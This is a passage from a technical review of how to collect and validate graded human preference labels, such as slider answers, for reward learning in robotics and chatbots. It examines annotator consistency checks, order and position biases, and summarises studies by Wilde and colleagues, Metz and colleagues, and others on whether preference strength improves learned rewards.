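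In their study of robot videos, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier pair after about every ten new ones. People gave the same answer 79% of the time with a conventional interface and 89% with the one that marks unusual moments. The second group also saw a message after each repeat that either praised their consistency or suggested a break, so the messages may explain part of the difference. Ten repeats are too few to judge one person, because someone who is consistent 80% of the time has a 12% chance of giving the same answer on six or fewer of them.

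Those repeats tested only which robot people preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) groups repeats by how strong the first preference was. Ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again. They preferred the same answer in 74% of the pairs they had first labelled "much better" and 59% of those they had labelled "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The paper's reward model then used only the "much better" labels.

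A lower rate is expected for slight preferences, though. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who judges a pair twice gives the same answer 52% of the time at a gap of 0.4 and 91% of the time at a gap of 3. Equal rates would be more worrying, because the grades would then be unrelated to how firmly people hold their preferences. Dropping all the "slightly better" labels would also leave only one grade, which can't show differences in strength.

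People sometimes score inconsistently because they have nothing to base a preference on. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. A robotics team that sees this pattern should change the clips before replacing the judges.

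### Swapped order

Some repeats should show the two clips with their positions swapped. Suppose a person always pulls the handle too far to the right by an amount b. Their stated preference for clip P is then too high by b when P is on the right and too low by b when it is on the left. Answers of 0.4 with P on the right and 0.2 with P on the left would suggest a true preference of 0.3 and a b of 0.1. Noise can produce the same difference in one pair, but with a σ of 0.35, averaging over fifty swapped pairs estimates b with a typical error of 0.035.

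If the program assigns the sides at random, the team can also check for a position effect without repeating any questions, because the average handle position over many questions should be near the middle. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on expert judgements of aesthetic quality, annotators chose option A in 53% to 70% of comparisons. Such figures suggest a position effect only if A and B were assigned at random.

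*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar pairs of texts were, and reversed the order of the texts when it repeated a pair. This tests stability and position together, so when two answers differ, it is unclear whether the rater was inconsistent or the order affected the rating. Distinguishing the two requires repeats in both the original and the swapped order.

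The order in which people see or hear the options also affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people read or listened to two chatbot responses in turn and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. The second response received about 2.6 points more. This matters little for clear preferences, since the median gap between ratings was 34 points for text and 20 for speech when people then named a winner. But when they called a tie, the average gap was only 3 to 4 points, close to the size of the order effect. Robot clips shown one after the other could have the same problem, so the program should vary which comes first.

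### The distribution of answers

A histogram of each person's answers shows whether they use the whole slider. If nearly all the answers are at the ends, the slider records little more than which behaviour the person prefers. The person may have a low saturation parameter, or may think the ends mean "clearly better" rather than "as different as possible".

Answers that cluster in the middle are harder to interpret. The person may be cautious or inattentive, or the clips may be too similar. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* found that similar clips are common when a program picks pairs on which its reward models disagree. The team can mix in a few obvious pairs, such as a cup on its saucer and a cup on the floor, and a few pairs of identical clips. An attentive judge should move the handle far for the obvious pairs and leave it near the middle for the identical ones.

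In *DAPPER*'s human experiment, people couldn't tell apart about 60% of the most similar pairs of videos, which gives some idea of how often the middle is a reasonable answer. Five people each judged the same 105 pairs, which showed a simulated four-legged robot, and took about seven seconds per answer. A reference video showed the target posture, with the body level and 45 centimetres above the ground, and people chose the closer match or answered "can't decide".

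The paper rescales height and tilt to run from 0 to 1, then calculates a robot's error by adding its deviations from the target and dividing by √2. The difference between two robots is the difference between their errors. Everyone could always decide when this difference was above 0.4, which corresponds to one robot that matches the target and another that is 16 centimetres too low and tilted by just over 3 degrees. The largest difference the tested postures allowed was about 0.57, so people were sometimes undecided over much of the range. When they chose, they were always right if the difference was above 0.3.

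These thresholds don't apply directly to strength labels. The participants matched robots to a given target instead of stating their own preferences, and nobody asked them how much better one robot was. Some pairs also looked very different even though they were almost equally far from the target, since a body 16 centimetres too high is as far off as one 16 centimetres too low. A team can still use the procedure by varying a few features in its own task, finding the smallest difference its judges can reliably use, and putting little weight on slider positions for smaller differences.

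### Chains of three behaviours

A person can pass every check so far and still distort the gaps. Suppose someone always moves the handle by the square root of the reward gap. If A leads B by 0.25 and B leads C by 0.25, A leads C by 0.5. The person answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, and gives exactly the same answers when the pairs come round again. But the two smaller answers add up to 1, not 0.71. The team can look for this by calculating

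closing error = (A over B) + (B over C) − (A over C).

If people move the handle in proportion to the gap, the closing error averages zero. A positive average means they exaggerate small gaps relative to large ones, and a negative average means the opposite. The check needs many chains because all three answers contain noise. With a σ of 0.35, one closing error has a standard deviation of 0.61, and the average over 50 separate chains has a standard error of 0.09. The behaviours should be close enough that no answer reaches the end of the slider. The program should also use other answers to decide the order of A, B and C, since using the same noisy ones would bias the result.

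The check is coarser with verbal grades. If A is rated "much better" than B, and B at least "slightly better" than C, A should be rated "much better" than C.

Chains can also reveal people who are guessing. When someone chooses at random, one chain in four forms a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing an annotator's stability with such chains instead of repeated questions, because nobody can pass by remembering an earlier answer. The proposal is theoretical and leaves the intensity of preferences for future work.

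### Differences between people

To compare how people use the scale, the team can give everyone the same 15 or 20 pairs and plot each person's answers against the group's average. If the points lie close to a line with a slope of 0.5, the person agrees with the group but moves the handle half as far. If the points are widely scattered, the person is either inconsistent or has different preferences, and showing them the same pairs again can reveal which.

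Annotators can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. When those in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* rated items one at a time from 1 to 5, one gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. They varied less when they compared pairs, but their share of ties still ranged from 0% to 26%.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how well people agree. Their 94 participants each rated responses from about 20 of 100 conversations. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, and not from differences between raters or noise. For a single rater it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. If r is this figure, the average of k raters has a reliability of

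k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With about nine raters, it reached 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech.

The low figures for single raters don't show that one person's slider answers are mostly noise. The measure treats differences in generosity between raters as error, but a rater's generosity cancels out when one of their ratings is subtracted from another. It also treats differences in taste as error, although a robot that serves one person should learn that person's taste. The low figures matter more to a project that wants one reward function for everyone.

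The study's comparison of text and speech raters may be more relevant to robots. The two groups preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would give, and speech raters named a winner at smaller rating gaps. If the medium can change both the preference and the scale, a team that collects labels on videos should repeat part of its pilot with people who watch the real robot.

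### Drift during a session

People's standards may change as they see more behaviours, and their attention may fade. If the robot is learning during the session, the team needs to show the same few pairs at the start, middle and end to detect these changes. Comparing labels from the first and last quarters isn't enough, because the later clips will be better.

Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average ratings over 20 trials, even though people got faster. They interpret the faster answers as a sign of practice rather than falling effort. However, answers can become noisier while their average stays the same, and detecting this would require repeated questions from both early and late in the session. Robot sessions can also involve many more questions. Lyu and colleagues' participants judged 115 pairs, and even in their earlier, shorter test, one person called the work "incredibly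 tedious".

Feedback given while an agent is acting may be especially unstable. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected such feedback from 50 people and gives examples where nearly identical stretches of behaviour, at least 100 time steps apart, received very different values. The examples don't show whether the cause was drift or ordinary noise.

### How well people can report strength

There is some evidence that people's reports of preference strength are meaningful. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, the average rating gap was much larger when people chose a winner (42 points for text and 28 for speech) than when they called a tie. But people chose just after giving the ratings, so they may have been trying to be consistent. Khorasani and colleagues found that another annotator agreed more often when the label was stronger. They point out that this doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced,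 or whether a stronger label reflects a larger reward gap or a less noisy judgement.

Kaufmann and colleagues call self-reported strength "inherently noisy" and give this as one explanation for the small gain it brought. Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve this. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the two groups differed clearly in consistency, but their average confidence did not differ significantly (4.8 and 5.3 out of 7).

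These studies give some support for distinguishing slight from clear preferences, but very little for exact ratios, which the robot needs when it chooses between the fast and slow paths. None of them had people rate the same pair of robot clips twice with a slider, so a robotics team will have to collect that evidence itself.

Consistency checks also miss people who answer a different question from the one asked. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can answer every repeated question the same way. A judge who thinks only about speed when the team is asking about safety may also be consistent. Asking people to explain a few of their answers is a simple way to detect this.

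### When a check fails

If the answers are noisy but otherwise sound, the team can use fewer grades. With a σ of 0.35, two exact answers must be 0.63 apart for single readings to fall in the right order 90% of the time. The slider has room for only about four positions that far apart, compared with about a dozen if σ is 0.1. Merging existing answers into fewer grades adds no information, and a model with the correct noise level could use the original positions. Merging can still help if the noise model is doubtful. In the next round, four buttons may be easier to use than a slider.

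When people are consistent but use the slider differently, each person needs their own fitted scale. *PEBS* (2026) does this for 0–100 ratings by estimating how far each rater stretches and shifts the scale, then pulling those estimates towards the group's average. Suppose one person's answers suggest a stretch of 0.5 and the group's average is 1. If the two figures are equally reliable, the program uses 0.75. More answers from that person would move the result closer to their own estimate. For a slider between two clips, the shift is the sideways pull b, which the program can subtract.

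When the order of the strengths seems right but the strengths along a chain of comparisons don't add up, it is safer to use their ranks than their values. A person who moves the handle by the square root of the gap still ranks a larger gap above a smaller one, so a method such as ResponseRank can use their answers. The shuffled-strength control showed that wrong ranks can do more harm than having no ranks, so the program should rank one comparison above another only when their answers differ by clearly more than the noise.

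Binary labels are the better choice if people asked twice about the same pair prefer the same clip both times, but the strength of their first answer doesn't predict the strength of their second. If they don't prefer the same clip both times, binary labels won't be reliable either, and the team has to change the clips, the instructions or the length of the session.

Removing inconsistent annotators may change which preferences the robot learns, as well as how noisy they are. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A team that excludes annotators should therefore train the reward model both with and without their labels.

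## Testing whether strength improves the learned reward

Even if people report preference strength consistently, using it may not improve the robot's behaviour. To find out, a team has to learn reward functions with and without strength, keep everything else the same and compare the results.

### Designing a fair comparison

A team can start by training two reward functions on one set of slider answers, the first using the slider positions and the second using only their directions. Both use the same answers, so differences between people or questions can't explain the result. Training a third reward function on shuffled strengths, as Kaufmann and colleagues did in their control, shows whether the strengths helped or only the change of training method did.

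This test assumes that people would choose the same behaviour in each pair whether they answered with buttons or a slider. To check this, the team also has to collect answers separately in each format, with half the people starting on the slider and half on the buttons. If a program picks the pairs based on earlier answers, each format gets different pairs, so the result combines the effect of the labels with the effect of the pairs.

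The slider should be compared with a three-way choice as well as a binary one. With only two buttons, people have to guess when the clips look alike, so the slider could do better merely because its middle position lets them avoid guessing. An "about equal" button also lets them avoid guessing, but it doesn't record how strong a preference is. The instructions for the button also matter. The prompt *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses to compare robot videos allows a tie only if both videos show the same level of task completion, so that ties remain informative.

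The two formats should be compared at equal answering time as well as at equal numbers of questions. Suppose a binary answer takes 10 seconds and a slider answer takes 12. Half an hour then yields 180 binary answers or 150 slider answers, so the added information about strength has to make up for 30 fewer answers. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ran an equal-time test of an interface for comparing groups of clips. Agents trained on its answers earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for agents trained on ordinary pairwise comparisons, and did better in seven of ten sessions. A test with equal numbers of preferences would have missed the interface's main advantage, which is that people give more preferences in the same time.

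The recorded time should include only the time people spend on the questions. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person gave 1,000 usable answers about a simulated drone in 4 hours and 43 minutes, but this total includes the agent's training. The two people in *LEMUR* (2026) each answered 200 questions about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per question, though they were the paper's own authors. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) offers a better model for a robot study. Its ten participants also rated the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward function, so the study measured both the burden of answering and the result.

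A reward function that predicts held-out answers well does not always produce a well-behaved agent. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low prediction error guarantees good behaviour, but that for any fixed error above zero there are realistic datasets for which the agent can still behave badly. The main cause is that an agent in training moves towards behaviours that the data rarely covered. Judging only the trained agent can also mislead, because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out, a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward function. A team should therefore report prediction and behaviour separately, and train several new agents on each finished reward function.

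A simulated task supplies a true reward for judging the agents, but people's preferences don't always match it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. *CRED* (2026) gave real people a known standard through its instructions, which said, for example, that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. The study then compared the reward functions learned from their answers with the one the instructions implied. The drawback is that people who follow instructions are applying someone else's preferences.

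Finally, the test needs a decision that depends on preference strength. If the robot always knows what its actions will lead to, the learned reward only has to rank trajectories correctly. A better test offers the robot the fast and slow paths at several levels of collision risk and checks which one it takes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a suitable measure, which compares a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories with those the reward function implies. A path with a one-in-ten risk of collision is one such distribution.

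### Alignment, relative reward and log-likelihood

Wilde and colleagues tested their slider model with three measures. *Weight alignment*, the cosine used in their error bound, compares the learned weights ŵ with the true weights w*:

alignment = (ŵ · w*) / (|ŵ| × |w*|).

The dot means the program multiplies matching weights and adds the results. An alignment of 1 means the learned weights have the right proportions, so every reward gap is correct apart from a shared scale factor. An alignment of 0 means the two sets of weights are at right angles.

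An alignment below 1 doesn't show how well the robot will behave. For example, the cup-carrying robot has true weights of 0.8 for steadiness and 0.6 for speed. If its three possible routes have features (1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.2, 1), the middle route is best, with a reward of 0.98. Learned weights of (0.87, 0.50) have an alignment of 0.99 but give the highest reward to the steadiest route, while learned weights of (0.53, 0.85) give it to the middle route despite a lower alignment of 0.93.

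*Relative reward* measures the behaviour itself:

relative reward = true reward of the trajectory chosen with ŵ / true reward of the trajectory chosen with w*.

In the example, the relative reward is 0.92 / 0.98 = 0.94 for the weights with the higher alignment and 1 for the others. Its main limitation, according to Wilde and colleagues, is that it covers only the situations tested. If someone blocks the middle route, the robot with a relative reward of 1 chooses the fast route, although the steady one is better.

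The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every route's reward changes no preference, but raises the ratio from 0.94 to 0.99. A team can avoid this by scoring each route by its position between the worst route and the best. The steady route then scores (0.92 − 0.76) / (0.98 − 0.76), or 0.73.

Both measures require the true weights, so Wilde and colleagues could use them only in simulation. With real people they used *validation log-likelihood*, which measures how well the program predicts answers it has not learned from:

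log-likelihood = log( average of P(held-out answers | candidate) over the posterior ).

A higher score is better, so −30 is better than −50. The score doesn't directly measure the robot's behaviour, and it becomes less sensitive as the assumed noise grows. On a slider with steps of 0.1 and noise of σ = 0.1, a candidate that predicts the middle gives the middle position a probability of 38%, and a position half a unit away about 3 in a million. If σ is 0.35, these probabilities are 11% and 4%, so a bad prediction lowers the score far less.

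In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) later reviewed the measures that researchers use for reward learning with simulated people. They found that most fall into two classes, and showed with a worst-case analysis and several examples that both classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

### The driving simulation

Wilde and colleagues' main simulation was of one car driving near another. Ten features described each trajectory, including how well the car kept to its lane, its speed, its distance from the other car, how smoothly it drove and the lane it ended in. They drew 71 sets of true weights at random and combined each with four saturation parameters (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gave 284 simulated people. Each method ran once per simulated person and asked 20 questions about pairs from a set of 200 trajectories. The noise was σ = 0.1.

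The baseline was a three-way choice. Wilde and colleagues also tried a binary choice and say it did slightly worse. The table shows the average results after 5, 10 and 20 questions.

| Questions chosen by | Answer format | Alignment after 5, 10, 20 | Relative reward after 5, 10, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Slider | 0.62, 0.81, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.98, 1.00 |
| Information gain | Three-way | 0.52, 0.67, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.98 |
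| Maximum regret | Slider | 0.57, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | Three-way | 0.47, 0.59, 0.67 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.96 |
| Random | Slider | 0.52, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.99 |
| Random | Three-way | 0.40, 0.52, 0.63 | 0.85, 0.89, 0.93 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The main text gives slightly different ones. For example, the final alignments with information gain are 0.86 and 0.77 in the text but 0.90 and 0.79 in the table. The slider does better in both, and Wilde and colleagues report that its advantage was statistically significant for every way of choosing questions.

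The slider improved alignment much more than behaviour. With information gain, the three-way choice already led to 98% of the best possible reward, which left little room for improvement. Before any questions, the relative reward was about 0.5, so both formats had closed nearly all of the gap.

Choosing questions by information gain helped about as much as using a slider. Alignment was 0.79 and relative reward 0.98 with three buttons and questions chosen by information gain, compared with 0.77 and 0.99 with a slider and random questions. A team that can't rely on its users' slider answers could therefore start by improving how it chooses questions.

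In the table, 10 slider answers gave at least as high an alignment and relative reward as 20 three-way answers for every method of choosing questions. In this simulation, the slider would therefore still have been worthwhile if each answer had taken up to twice as long as a three-way answer.

The ranking of the methods depended on the measure. With slider answers, choosing questions by maximum regret led to slightly better behaviour than choosing them at random, but also to slightly lower alignment and a lower log-likelihood. Wilde and colleagues' explanation is that a random validation set often contains mediocre trajectories, about which maximum regret questions give little information.

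An appendix reports a repeat of the simulation with 160 simulated people and noise of σ = 0.3. Every method did worse, but the slider still improved alignment and relative reward. The log-likelihoods were almost the same for both formats, partly because this measure barely penalises bad predictions when the noise is high. In an easier driving task with only four features, the slider's lead in alignment and relative reward was smaller.

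### Two studies with a drink-serving robot

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies in which people watched videos of a robot arm bringing a drink to a customer. The program chose its questions from 120 trajectories. Participants first filled in a form about what they wanted from the robot, such as which drink it should serve and how fast it should move. The form was meant to keep their answers consistent.

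Each participant answered ten questions per method, in random order. After each set of ten, they saw the trajectory the program now ranked best and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also gave ten slider answers to random questions, which served as the validation set. The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14.

| Study | Answer format | Questions | Log-likelihood | Rating of behaviour |
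|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slider | Random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First | Three-way | Random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| First | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second | Three-way | Information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider led to better predictions than the three-way choice in both studies (p < 0.001). But the ratings of the resulting behaviour did not differ significantly between the formats, and with random questions the three-way choice had the higher average rating.

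The studies were too small to rule out a useful improvement in behaviour. In the second, the slider's average rating was 0.3 points higher, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 on the two averages. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of about 1.0. Each person rated both results, so the real range may be narrower. A new study would need about 87 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3, if the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.

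Participants found the slider significantly harder to use than the three-way choice, rating its ease at 3.8 out of 5 in the first study and 3.6 in the second, compared with 4.5 and 4.6. They did not find it significantly more expressive. Wilde and colleagues consider the small loss of ease worth the better predictions. That may be true for a program that has to anticipate people's answers, but the ratings don't show it is for someone who only wants their drink served well.

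### Where the tests favoured the slider

The simulated people answered exactly as the slider model assumes, so the results show only how much the program gains if the model is right. A team could test what happens when the model is wrong by simulating people who move the handle by the square root of the gap, or who are less precise on difficult pairs, while leaving the program's assumptions unchanged.

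The three-way baseline was also unusually coarse. For it, Wilde and colleagues used the three-position version of their slider, which records "about equal" for any noisy position less than halfway from the centre to either end. A person with a saturation parameter of 1 would call two trajectories about equal unless their rewards differed by at least half the gap between the best and the worst.

In the earlier cup example, a person with a saturation gap of 1.0 puts the handle at 0.3 for a steadier trajectory. With σ = 0.1, the simulated three-way choice records "about equal" roughly 98% of the time, so it usually loses even the direction of the preference. A binary choice would favour the steadier trajectory more than 99% of the time. Real people probably reserve "about equal" for much smaller differences. The slider's lead over the three-way choice was largest with random questions, possibly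 because a program that chooses its questions can avoid many of those where the direction would be lost.

Wilde and colleagues defend the baseline with a result from the four-feature driving task. With information gain, their simulated three-way choice reached a higher alignment after 20 questions than Bıyık and colleagues had reported for the same task, which suggests that the baseline was not weak. However, the simulated people in the two papers made mistakes in different ways, so part of the difference may come from answers that were easier to learn from.

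In the studies with people, the validation answers also came from the slider. A program that learned from slider answers had data on how far each person tends to move the handle, while one that learned from button answers had to infer it. Wilde and colleagues argue that a good posterior should predict any kind of answer, but acknowledge that people's biases could differ between formats.

They therefore repeated the analysis on a validation set that mixed both kinds of answer. For each of the 18 participants in the first study, the program learned from only seven answers per method, then predicted three answers from the slider and three from the three-way choice. Both slider methods still did significantly better than the three-way choice (p < 0.05).

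This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because half the mixed set is still slider answers, which could account for the whole difference. Separate scores for the two kinds of answer would have been more informative.

The size of the log-likelihoods is another reason for doubt. A program that gave each of the 21 slider positions the same probability would score −30.4 on ten answers with natural logarithms, or −43.9 with base-2 logarithms (the paper doesn't state which it used). The three-way choice scored −51.2 and −46.0, both worse than either uniform score. Yet people gave the resulting behaviour average ratings of 3.9 and 4.2, so the program must have learned something about their preferences.

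A mismatch between the formats could explain this. In the model, a clear three-way choice means the slider would have been at least half-way to the end, apart from noise. If people actually make a clear choice whenever they see any difference, the program would predict much larger slider movements than they make, and it would be wrong with high confidence even if its weights were right. A fairer test would let the program learn each person's slider habits from a few extra answers before scoring it, or score only how well it predicts which trajectory the person prefers.

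Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions may have been enough to find a good trajectory with either format, since average ratings were already around 4 out of 5. A high rating shows only that the best trajectory is good, whereas a high log-likelihood shows that the program can also compare worse ones. The researchers propose testing more complex tasks, but greater complexity might not be enough. Their planner picks a trajectory whose result is certain, so neither the driving test nor the drink-serving test includes a choice like the one between the fast and slow paths.

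The studies held the number of questions equal but not the time. Wilde and colleagues don't report how long people took, so it is unclear how many three-way answers a person could give in the time ten slider answers take.

### Ratings and margins in other control tasks

Later comparisons trained neural reward models and then used them to train new agents, which tests behaviour more directly. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks. Six tasks involved walking, running or swimming robots from MuJoCo, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. None of the six kinds of feedback was a graded comparison, so the closest test of strength is to compare the results for ratings from 1 to 10 with those for plain comparisons.

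The program computed both the ratings and the comparisons from the true reward. For the ratings, it divided the range of clip returns into ten bands of equal width, so the difference between two clips' ratings roughly measured the difference between their returns. For the comparisons, it recorded only which of two clips had the higher return and left out pairs whose returns were very close. The reward models learned from the ratings by regression and from the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The datasets contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, and new agents trained on each finished reward model in five runs.

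Metz and colleagues conclude that other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions, which assign a reward to a typical state and action rather than a clip, generally gave the best results. The study therefore doesn't isolate the value of strength. It shows that numerical scores can work in control tasks, whereas Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons did much better than perfectly accurate scores. One possible reason for the difference is that ratings from 1 to 10 limit the range the network has to predict.

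Ratings lost much of their theoretical advantage once the answers contained errors. Metz and colleagues added noise to the answers and measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. The correlation fell considerably for both ratings and comparisons, but less for descriptions. The researchers based the amount of noise on simple assumptions and encourage studies with people to find realistic values. If people rate less consistently than they compare, adding equal noise to both makes ratings look better against comparisons than they would be in practice.

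Their most useful finding for test design is that a higher correlation between the learned and true rewards did not reliably lead to a better agent. In the Ant task, the learned rewards correlated well with the true ones, but the agents did poorly. In the Humanoid task, some agents came close to expert performance even though the correlation was low. A team that measures only how accurately a reward model has learned the gaps could therefore choose a model that produces a worse agent.

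In *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Makarov (2024) tested graded comparisons by training agents to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. A program compared pairs of clips by their true rewards. The reward model learned either from these plain comparisons or from comparisons with a margin that grew with the gap in true reward. The table gives the trained agents' average reward over five runs, with standard errors. Higher (or less negative) rewards are better, and the maximum for the cart task is 500.

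| Task | Comparisons | Plain | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | −1,030 ± 205 | −507 ± 238 |
| Pendulum | 25 | −369 ± 103 | −253 ± 43 |
| Pendulum | 50 | −239 ± 38 | −335 ± 41 |
| Pendulum | 100 | −432 ± 150 | −268 ± 35 |
| Pendulum | 200 | −309 ± 81 | −269 ± 53 |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 113 ± 87 | 106 ± 85 |
| Cart and pole | 25 | 50 ± 32 | 13 ± 3 |
| Cart and pole | 50 | 109 ± 88 | 201 ± 98 |
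| Cart and pole | 100 | 42 ± 8 | 211 ± 106 |
| Cart and pole | 200 | 144 ± 85 | 161 ± 79 |
| Cart and pole | 300 | 288 ± 92 | 432 ± 61 |
| Cart and pole | 500 | 402 ± 88 | 450 ± 45 |

Margins had the higher average in nine of the twelve rows. Assuming the runs were independent, every difference is less than twice its standard error. The largest difference relative to its standard error, at 50 comparisons in Pendulum, favours plain comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, margins would be ahead in at least nine of twelve rows about 7% of the time. More comparisons often led to worse agents, which suggests that random variation in training had a large effect.

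The thesis is therefore weak evidence, though its result agrees with the other tests. Makarov names the synthetic labels and the simple tasks as limitations. He also set the boundaries between strength levels using the true reward, which a team with real users wouldn't know. A run with the same margin on every comparison would have shown whether the gain came from the strengths or only from pushing the rewards further apart.

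Other evidence from control tasks is also incomplete. Kaufmann and colleagues used strengths that a program computed, and the questions Feng and colleagues asked also differed in how easy they were to answer.

### Robot studies with people since 2025

Recent robot studies with human labels mostly record only which behaviour people prefer. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, and had to pick one video in every pair. The drone study let its one annotator answer "I can't tell", but discarded those pairs. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls binary preferences ambiguous and noisy, and replaces them with freeform preferences rather than degrees of preference.

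*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) collected strength of preference on a slider, but used it to compare two ways of recording demonstrations rather than to learn a reward. Ten people compared robot clips from demonstrations recorded on video with clips from demonstrations given by remote control. The slider ran from −100 for a strong preference for the left clip to 100 for a strong preference for the right. People preferred the video method in 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those without a tie, so about 13% were ties.

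Those answers could be used for the simplest test described above, in which one reward function is learned from the slider positions and another from their directions. There were 45 pairs for each of 11 tasks, so each task would have limited data. The clips also showed only successful attempts, and teaching a robot to weigh a delay against a collision requires comparisons that include failures.

Wilde and colleagues' studies with people compared a slider with a three-way choice rather than a binary one, and the slider's clear advantage was in predicting further answers. Some papers nevertheless treat it as settled that recording strength improves the learned reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, says that graded comparisons "have been shown to outperform strict binary preferences".
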